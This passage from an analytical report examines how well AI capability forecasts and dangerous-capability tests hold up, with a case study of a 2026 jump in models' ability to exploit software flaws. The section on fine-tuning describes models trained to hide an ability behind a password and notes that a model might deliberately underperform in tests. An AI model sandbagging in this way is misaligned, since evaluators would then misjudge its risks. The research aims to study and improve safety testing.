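The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers, where researchers may have chosen tests that favored their own methods. A huge gain can also mean that extra compute barely helps on a particular test. Better training data combined with majority voting (sampling many solutions and submitting the most common answer) gave an estimated gain of 1,200,000× on one mathematics test and 6× on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues found some of the estimates implausibly high, and they expect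 several techniques used together to produce a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains.

The best-known example comes from hacking. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) presented a set of security tests from Meta. One test gave a model a program's source code and required it to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill into neighbouring memory. The model had to reply with a single input, without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, where 1 is complete success.

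Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, tested the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with scaffolding called Naptime. The scaffolding let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, and it automatically checked the model's solutions. The model's score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt to separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of extra attempts.

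| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's original score, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as the model exploiting 5% of the flaws, includes partial credit. In the reruns of the original prompt, every success was partial. Glazunov and Brand expected the score with that prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts the model had, so more attempts alone would not have revealed the ability. The two weaker models gained little from Naptime, partly because the prompt didn't mention that they had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to tell them this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20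 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The gain was much smaller on a harder test of memory flaws. After Glazunov and Brand improved crash detection and removed an unintended easy solution, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32 with one attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 with 20 attempts.

This case is good evidence that a published score can be far too low, but it does little to show that the missing technique was unknowable. The Project Zero team had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, well before Meta published its test, and step-by-step reasoning and debuggers were already familiar, so a better-equipped tester could have measured the higher score in April.

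The method behind reasoning models is a stronger example of a technique that arrived later. Outsiders who tested GPT-4o when it came out in May 2024 didn't have the method OpenAI later used to make o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives the usual estimate of a 10× gain, with a range of 1× to 100×. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch AI says the benefit for any particular benchmark is hard to predict.

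### Gains on recent models

Scaffolding still makes a large difference to some models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three kinds of scaffolding on a test of general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolding, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers halved the difference. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

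Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on scaffolding, but the results did not support it. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolding on the harder questions. The simplest scaffolding also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

Tailoring the scaffolding to the model's failures can produce larger gains. In *Self-Harness* (2026), such changes raised the GLM-5 model's score on AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, from 44.4% to 85.0% with the same tools and budget.

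How much a new technique adds depends heavily on how good the old one was. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had AI models rewrite scaffolding (which it calls a harness) to improve another model's scores. On GAIA, the test that Starace used, the average gain on a normalised scale was 0.31 when starting from a bare stub that scored zero, 0.16 when starting from a general-purpose coding agent, and 0.02 when starting from scaffolding that already scored 0.60. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. Models released over eight months also became steadily better at rewriting scaffolding, so new techniques may be discovered faster in future.

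Comparisons of coding agents have had mixed results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better with their makers' coding agents than with a minimal one. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, found that those companies' agents did not seem to beat METR's own fairly simple scaffolding.

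Scaffolding may also reach a limit. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) repeatedly improved the scaffolding of two small models. On tasks not used to guide the changes, scores rose from 0.16 to 0.30 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.32 to 0.44 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Far fewer runs failed by getting stuck in loops, but failures due to weak planning did not become less common.

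These results favour the view that careful testing removes much of the error, since the later gain was small where the starting scaffolding was good. But they mostly compare variations on known methods, so they can't show how much a new kind of technique, like reasoning training in 2024, would add to a well-tested model.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

A tester who can't guess future prompts might fine-tune the model on the dangerous task instead. If some prompt could bring out the ability, training directly on the task probably would too. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Elicitation Game*. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model solved examples or writing the start of its answer was moderately effective, and altering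 its internal activity did not work.

The researchers knew what they had hidden and had examples of it, but a tester looking for an unknown ability has neither advantage. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that could find a kind of security flaw no human has identified. Nobody could fine-tune it to show this ability because, as they put it, "We can't train on examples we don't have." A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, which would make a low score even weaker evidence of safety.

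Some training methods work even when the tester has no example answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), training without human-written answers matched or exceeded training with them on a variety of tasks. Reinforcement learning can also work without examples if a computer can recognise success, for instance by checking whether a program crashes. But the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward it, and no quick, safe check exists for most steps in making a biological weapon. Both methods also require someone to think of the task first.

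Fine-tuning also can't show the effect of every later technique. Even after fine-tuning, a model may fail at a task that it could do with a new tool, so testers have to consider separately what new tools or information might add.

### Estimating the usual gain

Developers could allow for unknown techniques by adding a safety margin based on past gains. METR (2024) recommended such a margin, partly because attackers might steal a model's weights and improve it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), companies set their margins in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or in months. Developers could also make the warning level easier to reach. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as passing a dangerous task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and as reaching the warning level if it passed half the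 tasks.

To choose the size of the margin, a developer needs to know how fast an unchanged model improves as techniques accumulate. Davidson and colleagues called for research on this rate and on whether the total gain has a limit. There is still little evidence. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* attempts an estimate but warns that it contains a lot of guesswork. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of about three. But this estimate measures progress between newly trained models, which can benefit from better data and designs that no one can add to a model already released.

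If later techniques multiply a model's effective compute by $g$ each year, a tenfold margin lasts $\ln 10 / \ln g$ years. That is 5.7 years if $g$ is 1.5, 2.1 years if it is 3, and one year if it is 10. Published weights remain available indefinitely, so any fixed margin will run out unless the gains level off. That may not matter much by then, because attackers may prefer a newer and stronger model.

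An average rate can also be badly wrong for a single ability. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using human feedback, the compute-equivalent gain was over 3,900× at following instructions, but there was no gain on many language tests. A developer worried about one dangerous ability can't tell from the average which of these cases it will resemble.

### Testing again after release

Developers can also forecast over shorter periods. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accepts that no test team can match several years of work by the whole machine-learning research community. But the team only has to match the likely attackers at the time of each test, and it can read the same published methods as they do. A hundred full-time testers would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled. If the developer repeats the test whenever techniques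 improve, each result only has to hold until the next test.

Attackers may still find a new technique between tests. If a company retests every six months and techniques appear at random times, each goes undetected for three months on average. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring how customers use the model, which could shorten the delay. Retesting also usually covers only the abilities a developer already worries about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and most were near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

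Redwood Research notes that, above all, the method depends on keeping the model on secure servers, where the company can restrict or withdraw it after a bad test result. If the weights are public, new test results can still be used to warn governments and likely victims, but the developer can no longer take the model away from attackers. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs a forecast covering years of future techniques, including those nobody has thought of yet.

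## The 2026 jump in AI hacking ability as a test case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was much better at attacking software than its predecessors. The company withheld general release and gave selected businesses and open-source developers access so that they could fix important software first. Forecasters already knew that hacking was a dangerous capability, and several organisations had measured it for years. The case can therefore show what forecasters missed and whether other evidence would have helped.

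### From 2 working exploits to 181

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't allow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on flaws that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment as a standard test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test has 250 trials, according to Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model), so Mythos Preview's success rate was 72%.

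Nearly all of the 181 successful runs used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, however, it exploited only four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Mythos Preview had therefore become reliable at exploiting a small number of flaws, which Opus 4.6 could barely do.

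Carlini and colleagues say that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anyone who looked only at the skills the company was trying to teach would have missed the danger, but a forecaster could have expected hacking ability to improve along with coding ability.

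*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AISI, provides independent evidence. AISI tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a cyber range (a practice network) called The Last Ones, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

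### Seven months ahead of the trend

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 the institute shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. A year of progress multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, substantially exceeded both trends.

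The February estimate did not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows that the curve described the past well, but the curve could still fail on the next model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the surprise in months. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). A planner who trusted the line would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027 across the full interval.

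People already expected models to get better at hacking, so the forecasting error was mainly about the date. But nobody could have used this exact index to make a forecast in March, because Epoch AI didn't publish it until June. Much of the measured jump also came from a few tests, two of which appeared only after Mythos Preview.

### Tests that were too easy

By April, the older tests could no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark, in every one of ten trials. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI thinks CyberGym is essentially saturated too, partly because about 5% of its tasks don't describe the flaw clearly enough.

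*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Many earlier tests asked only for proof that a flaw existed. A model could do well on them without being able to use the flaw to cause harm, so their scores gave little warning of when it would gain that ability.

AISI's time horizon estimates had a similar problem. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long but not how long.

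AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, to make new results comparable with old ones. Without that cap, the success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. Recent models gained the most from larger budgets, so a fixed cap can make AI progress look slower than it is.

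The results were also confusing because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some people who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, or used saturated tests, concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

The early checkpoint never completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. A newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts and finished The Last Ones more often. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimate of what AI can do.

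### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them. Anthropic had sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found, and every one was real.

Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Part of the increase may have come from people searching harder, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

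The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

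A forecaster who treated hacking as a single skill would have missed this imbalance. Models could already find flaws but were weak at exploiting them, so better exploitation alone was enough to make complete attacks much more likely.

### What could explain the jump

The size of the jump depends heavily on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects from roughly 7,000 starting points, and the company grades the worst crash on five levels of severity. The table shows the two lowest levels and the highest.

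| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score for reproducing known flaws | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels of severity | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Crashes at the highest level, giving full control | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits in ExploitGym, from 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| Working exploits in the Firefox test | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 |

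Measures of partial progress rose 1.2- to 2.4-fold, while complete exploits rose at least tenfold on the two tests where Opus 4.6 had produced any. Pass-or-fail scoring can produce this pattern, because a small gain at each step greatly raises the chance that every step succeeds. This scoring accounts for much of the apparent suddenness, though the harm itself may still be all-or-nothing.

A steep rise also remains under a more detailed score. ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues describe, breaks the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities and tests models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the middle stages. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably get past the next barrier, and it gained full control using 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model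 did so even once with the same scaffolding. (One managed it for two flaws with its own private scaffolding.)

These results fit the idea that several skills became strong enough to work together. In their own testing, Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both build the parts of an attack and combine them. However, this explanation came after the jump. To forecast the jump this way, someone would have needed earlier models' success rates at each stage of an attack, measured on tasks like those in ExploitBench.

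Larger budgets explain little of the difference in exploitation. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and both models had two hours for each flaw in ExploitGym. Spending explains the rise in reported flaws much better.

A new training recipe may explain why the model improved so much in general. Anthropic's own index of overall capability began rising faster at Mythos Preview, though how much faster varied significantly with the choice of data and method. After interviewing the people involved, the company credited specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from AI. It has not published the details and concedes that this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public. Even if the account is right, the combination of skills is still needed to explain why exploitation rose so much more than other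 measures.

Finally, Mythos Preview may have been the first sign of a faster trend. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether the model was an isolated break or part of a new pattern. A faster trend would also need its own cause, such as better training methods or more computing power.

One measure of hacking ability had already been growing extremely fast. Anthropic tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and adds up how much money they could steal in a simulation. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for later models, including Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues based the newer figure on only 12 exploits, and a few valuable contracts can dominate a dollar total. Still, someone following this measure would have been less surprised by a large jump than someone relying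 on AISI's 8-month doubling time.

### What people could have known beforehand

In March 2026, outsiders knew that models were improving at hacking. They also knew that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them, which Anthropic had said publicly that month. But they had little basis for predicting when exploitation would catch up, because the public tests were too easy and Anthropic's research advances were secret.

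Better tests might have warned outsiders. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, and both showed that Opus 4.6 had already made some progress. If researchers had built them a few months earlier, outsiders could have seen that progress in February, when Opus 4.6 came out. They might still have got the date of the jump wrong, because one model's first progress is not enough to fit a trend, but they would have had a reason to prepare for a sudden improvement. Two successes on the Firefox flaws were already a sign that the true success rate wasn't zero.

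Anthropic had more information because it knew the training methods and planned computing power, and could test every checkpoint. The early checkpoint was noticeably weaker than the April version, so the company could have watched the ability grow between them. That would have given it a warning during development, perhaps only weeks before the model was ready, rather than a forecast before training.

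Public trends failed to predict the jump, which is good evidence for the Grade 3 claim that published data did not help much, but weak evidence for the Grade 2 claim that nothing knowable before training would have helped. To support the Grade 2 claim, Anthropic would have to show that it had made a serious forecast from smaller models, with graded tests of each stage, and had still been badly wrong. If the jump depended on a new research idea, the Grade 2 claim was true only until someone at the company had that idea.

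### Later models and the trend

Other developers soon matched at least part of the advance. On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. The comparison used the weaker, early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so it made the two companies look closer than they were. Even so, GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, so a secret method at one company can't fully explain the jump.

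Anthropic's next model of this type, Mythos 5, came out in June, and its test results suggested a return to ordinary progress. METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and they did not focus on hacking. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Anthropic reported a modest gain in success rate, from 29.2% for Mythos Preview to 36.7% for Mythos 5.

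AISI was surprised again when AI models solved Zero Energy, a harder range that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". The UK's AI minister said that nobody was expected to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

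Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, but its safeguards were switched off and it faced no security team. A set-up error also gave it a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power.

Zero Energy makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. But a score that goes from no successes to complete success doesn't show how fast the underlying skills improved, so it doesn't provide a new doubling time. For the first time, AISI also saw the models do original security research on their own, so forecasters may have been wrong about the kind of behaviour to expect as well as the date.

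### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters underestimated progress in other areas too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast about software tasks that Cotra made on 14 January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours.

In February, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. But the model at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. By 5 March, Cotra had raised her forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours. To go from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months.

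Her January forecast allowed too little for the possibility that progress had become faster. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she went only a little above that. If she had assumed a doubling every four months, five hours would have become 40 in a year, the top of her range. She could have made that calculation in January, although she didn't yet know which trend would continue.

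Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Two of Todd's own five formal forecasts were clearly too low. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

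Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. He predicted a rate about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he thought about benchmark gains in percentage points. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, someone who expects the same gain again will predict 6%, but another doubling would take it to 8% and the next to 16%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

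Repeated misses in one direction are a sign of bias, and a forecaster can correct bias even if the remaining error is due to chance. Suppose $T$ is the date when an ability arrives and $f$ is the forecast. The average squared error is

$\mathbb{E}[(T-f)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(T) + (\mathbb{E}[T]-f)^2$

The first term is the scatter in the dates themselves, and the second is the bias. If abilities arrive five months earlier than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of three months, the total is $9 + 25 = 34$. Moving every forecast five months earlier would remove the 25 and leave the 9 that comes from scatter.

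It is harder to tell how much bias there is. If five forecasts were unbiased and independent, the chance of all five results being above the median forecasts would be 1 in 32. But AI forecasts often share assumptions. If all five depended on whether the faster trend would continue, five misses might be little more informative than one. A better test is whether a correction improves forecasts of later events, as Todd reports that his did. A correction can also become a new bias if progress slows. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high, and he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

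An advance that surprises even experts may still have been predictable. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given such a success only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. But one correct forecast among many can be luck, so his doesn't prove that the advance was predictable. To find out, researchers would have to check whether Schmidt's reasoning, or anyone else's, also leads to good forecasts of other advances.

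Correcting a bias may still leave a large error. AISI had almost halved its estimate of the doubling time two months before Mythos Preview, but the model exceeded even the new trend. One model's result can't show how much of the remaining gap was bias and how much was chance.
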